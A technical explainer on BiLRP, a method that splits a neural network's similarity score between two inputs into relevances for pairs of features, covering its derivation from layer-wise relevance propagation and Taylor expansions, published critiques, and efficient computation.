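# BiLRP: explaining a similarity score by pairs of input features

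## What BiLRP explains, and the methods it builds on

BiLRP is an explainable machine learning method that shows why a neural network gives two inputs a high or low similarity score. Given two photographs, for example, it divides the score among pairs of image parts, one from each photograph, so that a reader can see what in the first matched what in the second. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP as an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique for explaining classifiers.

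Search engines, clustering and anomaly detection all rely on similarity scores, which are hard to check. Suppose a network gives a high score to two photographs of birds. The score could come from the birds' heads, the branches or the blue sky, and anyone using the network to sort a bird archive needs to know which. Collecting reference scores is laborious because a person would have to inspect many pairs and give each an exact score. Developers often pick the model that does best on a related task instead, but a model can do well there for a bad reason if the test data are unrepresentative. Researchers call this the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching the questioner's body language. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, mention a competition-winning image classifier that recognised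 horses by a copyright tag.

### The similarity model

The network in question is an encoder, written φ. It maps an input x with d features (pixel values, for example) to an embedding φ(x), a list of h numbers. The same encoder processes the second input x', which gives the computation two branches, and the similarity model takes the dot product of the two embeddings:

$$y(x, x') = \langle \phi(x), \phi(x') \rangle = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$$

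The score is high when the two embeddings have large entries of the same sign in the same positions. Many systems also divide the dot product by the lengths of the two embeddings (cosine similarity), which only rescales the score for a given pair of inputs. As the encoder, developers often use a network trained for another purpose, such as image classification, and take the activations of one of its hidden layers as the embedding. BiLRP can be applied to the encoder without retraining it.

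In the simplest case the encoder is a matrix W with h rows and d columns, so that φ(x) = Wx. Write $W_{:,i}$ for the i-th column of W, which holds the weights through which feature i enters the embedding. Multiplying out the dot product gives

$$y(x, x') = \langle Wx, Wx' \rangle = \sum_{ii'} \langle W_{:,i}, W_{:,i'} \rangle \, x_i x'_{i'}$$

Each term pairs a feature i of the first input with a feature i' of the second. It is large when both features are present and W maps them to similar directions in the embedding. Eberle and colleagues take each term as the joint contribution of its two features to the similarity. From here on, this contribution is called the pairwise relevance $R_{ii'}$.

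A small example makes this concrete. Let W have the rows (1, −1) and (0, 2), and take x = (2, 1) and x' = (1, 3). The embeddings are (1, 2) and (−2, 6), and the score is −2 + 12 = 10. The four pairwise terms are:

| | x'₁ = 1 | x'₂ = 3 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 2 | 2 | −6 | −4 |
| x₂ = 1 | −1 | 15 | 14 |
| Column total | 1 | 9 | 10 |

A heatmap on the first input gives one number per feature, so at best it would show the row totals, −4 and 14, but not that x₁ agrees with x'₁ and clashes with x'₂. Adding a second heatmap for the other input still does not show which features are paired. With two images of birds, the heatmaps could look the same whether eye matched eye and beak matched beak, or each eye matched the other bird's beak.

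Real encoders are nonlinear, so the columns of W are no longer available, but derivatives can replace them. The Hessian is the matrix of a function's second derivatives. Its entry for two input features measures how the output's rate of change with one feature varies with the other. For the linear model above, the Hessian entry for $x_i$ and $x'_{i'}$ is $\langle W_{:,i}, W_{:,i'} \rangle$, so multiplying it by the two feature values recovers the table's entry for that pair. Eberle and colleagues call this method Hessian × Product and use it as a baseline. They turn to LRP because the derivatives of deep networks tend to be noisy.

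Ordinary classifier explanations are poorly suited to similarity scores because most assume that the function is roughly linear near the input, whereas a dot product multiplies two things that both vary. Samek and colleagues give the product of two numbers as the simplest example of the difficulty. Its gradient at the origin is zero even though both numbers matter, because they matter only jointly. In their survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) draw the same conclusion for text encoders and argue that similarity scores require second-order methods. It is valid to hold the second input fixed and explain the score as a function of the first alone, but this again produces a single heatmap.

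### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP measures how much each feature of a single input x contributed to a classifier's score f(x). For a linear classifier $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the natural choice is $R_i = w_i x_i$, where $R_i$ is the relevance of feature i. Samek and colleagues point out three advantages of this choice. The relevances sum to the score, a property called conservation. They depend on the feature's value in this particular input as well as on its weight, so the same feature can matter in one image and be irrelevant in another. A positive relevance supports the prediction, and a negative one counts against it. The gradient gives only the weight $w_i$, which has none of these properties.

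A deep network is a stack of weighted sums with nonlinear functions in between, and LRP works through the stack one layer at a time. It starts with a forward pass, in which the network processes the input as usual and the software stores the activation of every neuron. In a typical image network neuron k computes

$$a_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

where j runs over the neurons of the layer below, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of the connection and $b_k$ is a constant, the bias. The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

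Then comes the backward pass. The relevance of the output neuron is its own score, before any conversion into a probability. LRP divides the relevance $R_k$ of each neuron among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, and every neuron in the lower layer adds up the shares that arrive:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_j z_{jk}} R_k$$

Here $z_{jk}$ is the contribution of neuron j to neuron k. In the simplest version of the rule, it is $a_j w_{jk}$, the amount that j added to the weighted sum of k. The fractions for each neuron k add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except that any bias absorbs a share. Once the procedure reaches the input, the relevances of the features form the explanation, usually shown as a heatmap.

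Consider a network with two features, of values 1 and 2, three hidden neurons A, B and C, and no biases. The weights from the two features are 2 and 1 for A, −1 and 2 for B, and 1 and −1 for C. The output neuron weights A by 1, B by 3 and C by 5. The weighted sums of the hidden neurons are 4, 3 and −1, the ReLU turns the last into 0, and the output is 4 + 9 + 0 = 13. Going backward, A has relevance 4, B has 9 and C has none:

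| Hidden neuron | Contribution of feature 1 | Contribution of feature 2 | Relevance of the neuron | Share for feature 1 | Share for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 4 | 9 | −3 | 12 |
| C | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For neuron B, feature 1 contributed −1 out of a sum of 3, so it receives −1/3 of 9, which is −3. Adding up the last two columns gives relevances of −1 and 14, which sum to the output of 13. Feature 1 increased A's activation but reduced B's, and B contributes more to the output.

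The gradient of this output is (−1, 7), and multiplying it by the feature values 1 and 2 gives −1 and 14 again. In ReLU networks without biases, the simplest LRP rule agrees with "gradient times input", so it shares the gradient's noise in deep networks. Other definitions of $z_{jk}$ give results that differ from gradient times input. One of these is LRP-γ, which gives positive weights extra influence and which BiLRP uses for most layers.

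LRP has allowed this freedom since Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) defined it, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy. They also warned that conservation is too weak to make an explanation meaningful. Suppose two features contribute 5 and −3 to a linear classifier's output of 2. A rule that splits the 2 according to the absolute size of the contributions gives 1.25 and 0.75. These sum to 2, but the second feature appears to support a decision it opposed. The proportional rule gives 5 and −3, which also sum to 2. A correct total is therefore a useful check on an explanation's arithmetic but rather weak evidence for its content.

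LRP is also fast. One explanation takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network, and Samek and colleagues say a good implementation on a graphics processor can produce hundreds of explanations per second. BiLRP depends on this speed because it needs many LRP explanations for each pair of inputs.

### From LRP to BiLRP

Besides the propagation rule, Bach and colleagues considered decomposing a prediction with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point using its value and derivatives there. Applying a single expansion to an entire deep network tends to fail because good reference points are hard to find and the gradients are noisy. In *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition* (Pattern Recognition, 2017; preprint December 2015), Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues replaced the single expansion with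 many simple ones, one per neuron. Their framework gave LRP a theoretical basis, since several of its rules are Taylor expansions around different reference points, and it offered a way to derive new rules for new kinds of layer.

These expansions were first-order, which suits a classifier with one input. In 2017 S. Leupold wrote a master's thesis at the Technische Universität Berlin on second-order Taylor decomposition for explaining spatial transformations of images. Eberle and colleagues cite the thesis among methods for simple matching models that compare input features directly. BiLRP extends second-order expansion to deep encoders by applying it at every layer, so it can explain similarities between embeddings that lie many nonlinear layers above the pixels. Their preprint came out in March 2020, and the final version appeared in IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence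 in 2022.

BiLRP was first applied to images, including scanned astronomical tables from early modern textbooks. In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) extended the method to text encoders built on the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, using propagation rules specific to its layers. Opitz and colleagues describe a closely related method, integrated Jacobians, which also attributes a similarity score to pairs of features. It integrates gradients along a path from an uninformative reference input to the actual input, whereas BiLRP uses the LRP rules.

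BiLRP itself takes three steps:

1. Feed both inputs through the encoder to obtain the embeddings φ(x) and φ(x'), and store the activations of all layers.
2. Treat every entry of each embedding as if it were the output of a classifier, and compute an LRP explanation for it. For entry m this gives a relevance $R_{im}$ for each feature i of the first input and a relevance $R_{i'm}$ for each feature i' of the second. These two arrays are the LRP factors, and they take 2h LRP explanations in total.
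3. For each m, form the outer product of the two lists of relevances, which is the table of all products of a number from the first list with a number from the second. Then add up the h tables:

$$R_{ii'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_{im} R_{i'm}$$

The similarity is a sum of products $\phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$. LRP writes each factor as a sum over features, so multiplying the two sums gives a sum over pairs of features. Eberle and colleagues show that for a deep encoder this shortcut gives exactly the same result as the layer-by-layer Taylor expansion.

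In the linear example above, LRP assigns relevances of 2 and −1 to the features of x for the first embedding entry, and 1 and −3 to those of x'. Their outer product has the rows (2, −6) and (−1, 3). For the second entry, the relevances are 0 and 2 for x and 0 and 6 for x', so the outer product has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 12). Adding the two outer products gives the rows (2, −6) and (−1, 15), the same four pairwise terms as multiplying out the dot product.

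## How a second-order Taylor expansion gives a rule for pairs of neurons

With a linear encoder, multiplying out the dot product gives the pairwise terms directly. A ReLU network has no single matrix to multiply out, so Eberle and colleagues get these terms from a Taylor expansion. Expanding the whole similarity model at once gives the Hessian × Product baseline. BiLRP comes from a similar expansion at every layer, which allows more freedom in choosing the reference point.

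### Expanding the whole model

Choose a reference pair $(\tilde x, \tilde x')$, one reference point for each input. The Taylor expansion expresses the score at (x, x') through the value and derivatives of y at the reference pair:

$$
\begin{aligned}
y(x, x') = {} & y(\tilde x, \tilde x') \\
& + \sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde x_i) + \sum_{i'} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x'_{i'}}\,(x'_{i'} - \tilde x'_{i'}) \\
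& + \sum_{ii'} \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\, \partial x'_{i'}}\,(x_i - \tilde x_i)(x'_{i'} - \tilde x'_{i'}) + \dots
\end{aligned}
$$

The zero-order term, on the first line, is the score of the reference pair and belongs to no feature. Each first-order term belongs to one feature of one input. The interaction terms on the last line each involve one feature of x and one of x', so only they can serve as pairwise relevances. (They have no factor of ½ because each mixed derivative occurs twice, once in each order.) The dots stand for second-order terms with two features of the same input and all terms of third order and above.

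For a general network, it is hard to find a reference pair at which these terms describe the score well. Eberle and colleagues therefore require the encoder φ to be positively homogeneous and piecewise linear. Positively homogeneous means φ(tx) = tφ(x) for every t > 0, so doubling the input doubles the embedding. Piecewise linear means the input space divides into regions and φ acts as a fixed matrix within each.

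A ReLU network without biases meets both conditions. Scaling its input by t > 0 scales every weighted sum by t, and the ReLU preserves that factor. Max-pooling also preserves it, because it outputs the largest of several activations. A bias breaks homogeneity. For example, doubling the input of the neuron max(0, x − 1) from x = 2 to x = 4 triples its output from 1 to 3.

Two facts follow from φ(tx) = tφ(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ shows that the gradient of each embedding entry $\phi_m$ is the same at tx as at x, so it does not change along the ray from the origin through x. Differentiating with respect to t and then setting t = 1 gives Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions:

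$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial \phi_m}{\partial x_i}(x) = \phi_m(x)$$

Now take (δx, δx') as the reference pair, with δ a small positive number. Setting δ to exactly zero would put every ReLU on its kink, where it has no derivative. The derivative of y with respect to $x_i$ at the reference pair is $\sum_m \frac{\partial \phi_m}{\partial x_i}(x)\, \delta\,\phi_m(x')$, which shrinks with δ because the other input's embedding shrinks. The mixed derivative contains no embedding, only two gradients, and these do not shrink. With Euler's theorem the terms add up as follows:

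| Terms | Total | Share of y at δ = 0.1 | Share of y at δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | δ² y | 1% | 0.01% |
| First-order, features of x | δ(1 − δ) y | 9% | 0.99% |
| First-order, features of x' | δ(1 − δ) y | 9% | 0.99% |
| Interaction | (1 − δ)² y | 81% | 98.01% |

The totals add up to y for any δ between 0 and 1, and as δ approaches zero the interaction terms take over the entire score. What remains is Hessian × Product:

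$$y(x, x') = \sum_{ii'} \big[\nabla^2 y(x, x')\big]_{ii'}\, x_i x'_{i'}$$

Here $\nabla^2 y$ is the Hessian, and the derivatives can refer to (x, x') instead of the reference pair because the gradients agree along each ray. Euler's theorem also proves directly that the terms sum to the score. The Hessian entry for i and i' is the sum over m of the products of two first derivatives, so

$$\sum_{ii'} R_{ii'} = \sum_m \Big(\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial \phi_m}{\partial x_i}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i'} x'_{i'} \frac{\partial \phi_m}{\partial x'_{i'}}\Big) = \sum_m \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x') = y(x, x')$$

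Eberle and colleagues assumed only positive homogeneity in the preprint and added piecewise linearity in the journal version. The sum above holds either way, but the expansion reduces to the interaction terms only if the second derivatives within each branch vanish. For example, an encoder whose single output is the length of a two-dimensional vector, $\phi(x) = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$, is positively homogeneous but curved. At x = (3, 4), with a second input of length 1, the expansion near zero has within-branch terms of 0.576 for $x_1$ with itself, 0.576 for $x_2$ with itself and −1.152 for $x_1$ with $x_2$. These sum to zero, so conservation still holds, but none of them disappears as δ shrinks. Some individual third-order terms grow like 1/δ. In a piecewise linear encoder, all of these terms are zero because φ has no curvature inside a region and the ray from the origin to x lies in one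 region.

Hessian × Product is therefore exact for this class of encoders, but it tends to explain deep ones poorly. Each entry is a sum of products of two "gradient times input" values, so noise in either gradient ends up in the table. Each ReLU's derivative switches between 0 and 1, and the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022, *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*). A small change to an image can then move it into a region with a very different gradient while barely changing the score. Researchers call this gradient shattering, and Eberle and colleagues describe the gradient as becoming larger, more variable and less informative with every added layer.

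Conservation does not prevent this, since large positive and negative entries can cancel in the sum. Averaging the derivatives along a path from the origin, as integration-based methods do, does not help either, because they are constant along that path for a bias-free ReLU network. Eberle and colleagues therefore treat Integrated Hessians, an existing method that integrates second derivatives, as reducing to Hessian × Product for these encoders.

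### One expansion per layer

BiLRP applies deep Taylor decomposition to pairs of neurons. Let k be a neuron in the first branch and k' a neuron at the same layer in the second, and let $R_{kk'}$ be the share of the similarity already attributed to the pair. At the embedding layer these shares are the terms of the dot product, so $R_{kk'}$ equals $a_k a_{k'}$ if k and k' are the same embedding entry, and zero otherwise. Each step then passes $R_{kk'}$ down to pairs (j, j') of neurons in the layer below.

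To do this with a Taylor expansion, one needs $R_{kk'}$ as a function of the activations in the layer below. The true function is unmanageable, since it includes the forward computation up to the embedding and the backward computation down again. Deep Taylor decomposition replaces it with a relevance model, a simple local substitute:

$$\hat R_{kk'}(a) = a_k\, a_{k'}\, c_{kk'} = \Big(\sum_j a_j w_{jk}\Big)^{+} \Big(\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k'}\Big)^{+} c_{kk'}$$

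The superscript + denotes the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The constant $c_{kk'}$ makes the model match the actual relevance at the current activations. As long as both neurons are active, the model is linear in each branch's activations, so its expansion has no second-order terms within a branch and no terms of third order or higher.

Next comes the root point. BiLRP starts from the actual activations and reduces them until the weighted sums of both neurons reach zero:

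$$\tilde a_j = a_j - t\, a_j\,(1 + \gamma\, 1_{w_{jk} > 0}), \qquad \tilde a_{j'} = a_{j'} - t'\, a_{j'}\,(1 + \gamma\, 1_{w_{j'k'} > 0})$$

The symbol $1_{w_{jk} > 0}$ equals 1 if the weight is positive and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0, all activations in a branch shrink by the same proportion. With γ > 0, activations that excite the neuron shrink faster than those that inhibit it. Each branch has its own step length, t or t'. The right length brings that branch's neuron exactly to the edge of its active range.

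At this root point both weighted sums are zero. The zero-order term is the product of the two sums, so it vanishes. Each first-order term still contains one of the sums undifferentiated, so it vanishes as well. For the pair (j, j'), the remaining interaction term is

$$t\, t'\; a_j\, \rho(w_{jk})\; a_{j'}\, \rho(w_{j'k'})\; c_{kk'}, \qquad \rho(w) = w + \gamma w^{+}$$

where $w^{+}$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Setting the first weighted sum to zero gives $t = a_k / z_k$, where $z_k = \sum_j a_j\, \rho(w_{jk})$, and t' has the same form. Substituting both and adding up what arrives from all pairs in the layer above gives the BiLRP propagation rule:

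$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{kk'} \frac{\rho(w_{jk})\, a_j\; \rho(w_{j'k'})\, a_{j'}}{z_k\, z_{k'}}\; R_{kk'}$$

The rule for pairs is the LRP-γ rule with pairs in place of single neurons. A pair (j, j') receives relevance only if both neurons are active and both feed into neurons k and k' that are jointly relevant. The denominator is a product of two sums, one for each branch, so BiLRP can later work on the branches separately.

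To see the effect of γ, suppose the embedding is a single ReLU neuron with weights 1 and −1 from the two neurons below. Their activations are (3, 1) for the first input and (4, 3) for the second, so the embedding neuron has activation 2 for the first input and 1 for the second, and the similarity is the product, 2. With γ = 0, the step lengths are both 1, the root points are the origin, and the four pairwise relevances are 12, −9, −4 and 3. These sum to 2, but their absolute values sum to 28.

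With γ = 1, ρ doubles the positive weight and leaves the negative one unchanged. The step lengths become 2/5 and 1/5, and the root points are (0.6, 0.6) and (2.4, 2.4), where the weighted sums are zero. The relevances are now 3.84, −1.44, −0.64 and 0.24, and their absolute values sum to only 6.16. As γ grows, the relevance of the pair of exciting neurons approaches 2, the whole similarity, and the relevances of the other pairs approach zero.

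*Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* derives this limiting case for a classifier, where the root search involves one ReLU neuron with positive inputs and a negative bias. The resulting z⁺ rule divides relevance according to positive contributions alone. BiLRP's search differs mainly in that it must bring two neurons to zero together.

Pooling layers need their own version because they have no weights. For any positively homogeneous layer, Eberle and colleagues place the root point just above zero, as in Hessian × Product, and obtain

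$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{kk'} \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_j}\, \frac{\partial a_{k'}}{\partial a_{j'}}\; \frac{a_j a_{j'}}{a_k a_{k'}}\; R_{kk'}$$

The two derivatives multiply to the mixed second derivative of $a_k a_{k'}$, and by Euler's theorem the shares for each pair (k, k') sum to one. In max-pooling, the product of the derivatives is 1 if j and j' are the neurons with the largest activations in their groups, and 0 otherwise. For example, if a max-pooling neuron covers activations 5 and 3 in the first branch and 2 and 7 in the second, all its relevance goes to the pair with activations 5 and 7. Min-pooling passes all the relevance to the pair with the smallest activation from each branch. Sum-pooling is a linear layer whose weights are all 1, so each pair's share is proportional to the product of its activations.

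### Conservation, the Hessian and the constant factor

Eberle and colleagues state three propositions about the rule, one of which is conservation. In a ReLU network with zero biases, the pairwise relevances sum to y(x, x'). For each pair (k, k'), the fractions in the rule sum to one over all pairs (j, j'), so every layer preserves the total, and the total at the embedding layer is the dot product. A zero denominator for a neuron with zero activation doesn't change the total, because that neuron has no relevance to pass on.

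Biases take a larger share of the score here than in an ordinary LRP explanation. If the embedding neuron in the example has a bias of 1, its activations become 3 and 2, and the similarity becomes 6. Multiplying out (2 + 1)(1 + 1) gives 2 for the pairs of neurons in the layer below, 3 for the products of one weighted sum and one bias, and 1 for the product of the two biases. If the biases keep their shares, only a third of the score reaches pairs of neurons.

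The other two propositions concern the factor that turns activations into relevance. Writing $R_{jj'} = a_j a_{j'} c_{jj'}$ at every layer changes the propagation rule into a rule for the factors:

$$c_{jj'} = \sum_{kk'} \rho(w_{jk})\,\frac{a_k}{z_k}\; \rho(w_{j'k'})\,\frac{a_{k'}}{z_{k'}}\; c_{kk'}$$

At γ = 0, BiLRP reduces to Hessian × Product. In that case $\rho(w) = w$ and $z_k$ is the neuron's own weighted sum, so $a_k / z_k$ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. These are the values of the ReLU's derivative, so $w_{jk}\, a_k / z_k$ is the derivative of $a_k$ with respect to $a_j$. The rule for c is then the chain rule for mixed second derivatives. Applying it from the embedding back to the input gives $c_{ii'} = [\nabla^2 y]_{ii'}$, and multiplying this by $x_i x'_{i'}$ gives the Hessian × Product baseline.

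On this basis, Eberle and colleagues call BiLRP a "robustified Hessian" in the journal version. With γ > 0, the ratio $a_k / z_k$ no longer jumps. Take γ = 1 and a neuron whose positive contributions add up to 3. With no negative contributions, its weighted sum is 3 and the factor on each positive weight, $2 a_k / z_k$, is 1, the same as the ReLU's derivative. If negative contributions bring the sum down to 1, the factor falls to 0.5, and at a sum of 0.1 it is about 0.06. The ReLU's derivative stays at 1 for every positive sum and drops to 0 at the kink, where the sum is 0.

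BiLRP thus builds something like a Hessian, layer by layer, giving little weight to neurons close to switching off. A slight change in the input can switch these neurons on or off, so damping them plausibly removes noise. But the result is no longer the Hessian of the similarity model, and the right amount of damping does not follow from this argument.

The remaining proposition is that $c_{jj'}$ is locally approximately constant. This matters because the derivation treated $c_{kk'}$ as constant while moving the activations to the root point. Eberle and colleagues argue by induction. At the embedding layer, $c$ is always 1 for matching entries and 0 for the rest. In the layers below, $c_{jj'}$ depends on the activations only through sums over many neurons, which dilute the effect of any one neuron, and through the factors of the layer above, which are nearly constant by the induction hypothesis.

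This proposition is an argument about sizes and, unlike the other two, has no error bound. At γ = 0 it holds exactly inside a linear region, since $a_k / z_k$ stays at 1. For positive γ, its accuracy depends on how close the neurons are to their kinks. In the example with γ = 1, raising the first activation for the first input by 10%, from 3 to 3.3, moves the ratio from 0.40 to 0.41. Raising the first activation for the second input by 10%, from 4 to 4.4, moves the ratio from 0.20 to 0.24. This change is larger, about a fifth, because 3 units of inhibition cancel most of the 4 units of excitation.

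A single activation has less effect in a wide layer, as Eberle and colleagues expect. But the root search changes all the activations of a layer together, and it can end far from its starting point. This generally changes the ratios unless all the activations are scaled by the same number, and a positive γ changes their proportions by design.

### How far Taylor's theorem supports the rule

Sixt and Landgraf dispute that deep Taylor decomposition provides a foundation, and they list BiLRP's original paper among the works that rely on it. They analyze the version for a single input, but their objections also apply to BiLRP because it runs the same root search in each branch and likewise assumes a constant factor.

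Sixt and Landgraf start from the theorem's condition that a first-order expansion of a ReLU network is reliable only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, since the gradient elsewhere may be entirely different. They prove that applying the expansion recursively, layer by layer, cannot enlarge this region, and note that nothing in the framework keeps root points inside it. They accept that the constant factor could be correct locally, provided the root point stays in the region, but not everywhere.

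This objection does not apply to the expansion of the relevance model itself, because the model contains only the neurons k and k' and is exactly bilinear while both are active. The weak step is replacing the true relevance with the model. Suppose the example also has a second neuron, with weights −1 and 2, and more layers follow. This neuron is inactive at the activations (3, 1), where its weighted sum is −1, but active at the first neuron's root point for γ = 1, (0.6, 0.6), where its sum is 0.6. The layers above would then receive a different pattern of activations at the root point, and the factor c computed at the original activations may not be correct there.

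*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had reached a similar conclusion about ordinary LRP, calling the deep Taylor foundation "inappropriate". It also proves that, under the framework's own assumptions, including all the higher-order terms yields the same propagation rules. This is consistent with where the error lies here, since the relevance model contains nothing for higher-order terms to capture.

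To see how often root points leave the region, Sixt and Landgraf built a network of three ReLU layers with ten neurons each, random weights, and biases of zero or below. For 1,000 random inputs, they compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at the root points. None of the four rules they tested, including LRP-γ with γ = 1, kept all its root points in the right region, and some root points gave the same network output as the input being explained. The network was tiny and untrained, but they reasonably consider one counterexample enough to refute the claim. They expect deeper networks to do worse because they have more regions.

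The experiment is not evidence against Hessian × Product, though. In a network without biases, shrinking all activations in proportion keeps them on a ray from the origin, along which the gradient is constant. With γ = 0, the region condition holds right up to the origin. Negative biases, like those in the test network, break this condition because every neuron with a negative bias switches off close to the origin.

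The other objection is about freedom of choice. A neuron's weighted sum is zero on an entire plane, and Taylor's theorem does not single out a point on it. Among the alternatives that Sixt and Landgraf review is the w² rule, which picks the root point nearest to the actual activations. Applied to the two branches of the example, it gives a third table for the same similarity of 2:

| Choice of root point | Root point, first input | Root point, second input | $R_{11}$ | $R_{12}$ | $R_{21}$ | $R_{22}$ |
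|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 12 | −9 | −4 | 3 |
| γ = 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | (2.4, 2.4) | 3.84 | −1.44 | −0.64 | 0.24 |
| Nearest point | (2, 2) | (3.5, 3.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every row sums to 2, and every root point makes the neuron's weighted sum zero. The rows disagree even on whether the pairing of an exciting neuron with an inhibiting one supports the similarity or counts against it. Nor do the possibilities end there. For any set of shares that add up to one, moving from the activations in the direction whose components are the shares divided by the weights leads to a root point that produces those shares, as long as no weight is zero. (It may require negative activations, which the framework advises against.)

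Sixt and Landgraf prove a more general result for the whole recursion. If the root points do not vary with small changes in the input, the explanation has the form of gradient times input. If they do vary, their derivatives also enter the formula, and a suitable choice of root points can produce any explanation. Sixt and Landgraf write that "a theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient". Both cases occur in BiLRP. With γ = 0, the root point is always the origin and the result is Hessian × Product, whereas with γ > 0, the root points move with the activations. Sixt and Landgraf argue that smooth activation functions would not solve the problem, because each further layer would add higher-order derivatives.

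Once the user has fixed γ for each layer, the table for a given pair of inputs is fully determined, so BiLRP cannot produce arbitrary explanations. There are also reasons to prefer BiLRP's search direction to the nearest root point. BiLRP's direction changes each activation in proportion to its size, so a neuron that is off receives no relevance, whereas the w² rule gives relevance to any neuron with a nonzero weight. These are sensible requirements for an explanation, but they do not follow from Taylor's theorem.

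A permissive theory can also allow rules that fail badly. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested many methods that propagate relevance by modified rules in *When Explanations Lie*, and found that all but one gave explanations that did not depend on the later layers' parameters. Sixt and Landgraf trace the z⁺ rule's failure to its propagation matrices. These have no negative entries, and their product quickly approaches a rank-one matrix, so relevance reaches the features in nearly the same proportions wherever in the upper layers it started.

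For BiLRP the consequence would be severe. If every embedding entry spread its relevance over the features of x in the same proportions $u_i$, and over those of x' in the proportions $u'_{i'}$, the explanation would collapse to

$$R_{ii'} = u_i\, u'_{i'}\; y(x, x')$$

This table sums to the score, but it is only the product of two heatmaps and contains no information about which feature matched which. Since LRP-γ approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows, using a very large γ in every layer risks losing this information. Convolutional layers partly limit the loss because they do little mixing between distant image locations.

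Much of BiLRP does not depend on the deep Taylor interpretation. Conservation holds because the redistribution fractions sum to one. The reduction to Hessian × Product at γ = 0 follows from the chain rule, and Hessian × Product has its own valid Taylor expansion for bias-free ReLU encoders. Combining separate explanations of the two branches does not require the deep Taylor framework either. Eberle and colleagues point out that another attribution method could replace LRP in this procedure, although the result would lose the deep Taylor interpretation.

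Taylor's theorem cannot justify how a positive γ divides relevance among the pairs, and in practice BiLRP uses a positive γ in most layers. The justification has to come from experiments. In one, Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count matching digits and compared BiLRP's pairs with the true matches.

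## Computing the explanation with one LRP pass per embedding entry

The pairwise propagation rule defines a BiLRP explanation, but applying it directly is impractical for a large network. It scores every pair of neurons in a layer, so the number of scores grows with the square of the number of neurons. Eberle and colleagues used VGG-16, an image classifier, as the encoder in many of their experiments. Its first layer has 64 feature maps, which for a 128 × 128 pixel image makes about a million neurons in each branch and about 1.1 trillion pairs. At four bytes each, the scores for this layer alone would take up 4.4 terabytes.

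If the embedding has h entries, then h numbers per neuron in each branch are enough to reconstruct every pairwise score. For n neurons per branch, that makes 2hn numbers instead of n². With h = 100, the first layer of VGG-16 requires about 210 million numbers, and ordinary LRP can compute all of them. The advantage shrinks as h grows and disappears when h reaches n/2.

### Why the scores factor

Write $q_{jk}$ for the fraction of neuron k's relevance that LRP-γ passes down to neuron j in the first branch, and $q_{j'k'}$ for the same fraction in the second:

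$$q_{jk} = \frac{a_j\,\rho(w_{jk})}{z_k}, \qquad q_{j'k'} = \frac{a_{j'}\,\rho(w_{j'k'})}{z_{k'}}$$

The pairwise rule multiplies the two fractions:

$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{kk'} q_{jk}\, q_{j'k'}\, R_{kk'}$$

At every layer, the scores have the form $R_{kk'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_{km} R_{k'm}$, where the first factor involves only the first branch and the second factor only the second. Eberle and colleagues prove this by induction, starting at the embedding and working down.

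At the embedding layer, $R_{kk'}$ is $a_k a_{k'}$ when k and k' are the same entry and zero otherwise. Let $R_{km}$ equal $a_k$ if neuron k is entry m and zero otherwise, and define $R_{k'm}$ in the same way for the second input. The product $R_{km} R_{k'm}$ is $a_k a_{k'}$ if k and k' are both entry m and zero otherwise, so summing it over m gives $R_{kk'}$.

Now suppose the claim holds at some layer. Substituting it into the pairwise rule and reordering the sums gives the scores one layer down:

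$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{kk'} q_{jk}\, q_{j'k'} \sum_m R_{km} R_{k'm} = \sum_m \Big(\sum_k q_{jk} R_{km}\Big)\Big(\sum_{k'} q_{j'k'} R_{k'm}\Big)$$

The two brackets are the new factors, $R_{jm}$ and $R_{j'm}$, so the claim holds at the lower layer too. Each bracket is also the standard LRP-γ rule, applied to relevance that started at entry m of one embedding. Pooling layers work the same way, with the fraction $\frac{a_j}{a_k}\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_j}$ in place of $q_{jk}$, which is how LRP usually treats them. Once the induction reaches the input, the result is

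$$\text{BiLRP}(y, x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x) \otimes \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x')$$

where ⊗ is the outer product and $\text{LRP}(\phi_m, x)$ is the LRP explanation of embedding entry m for input x.

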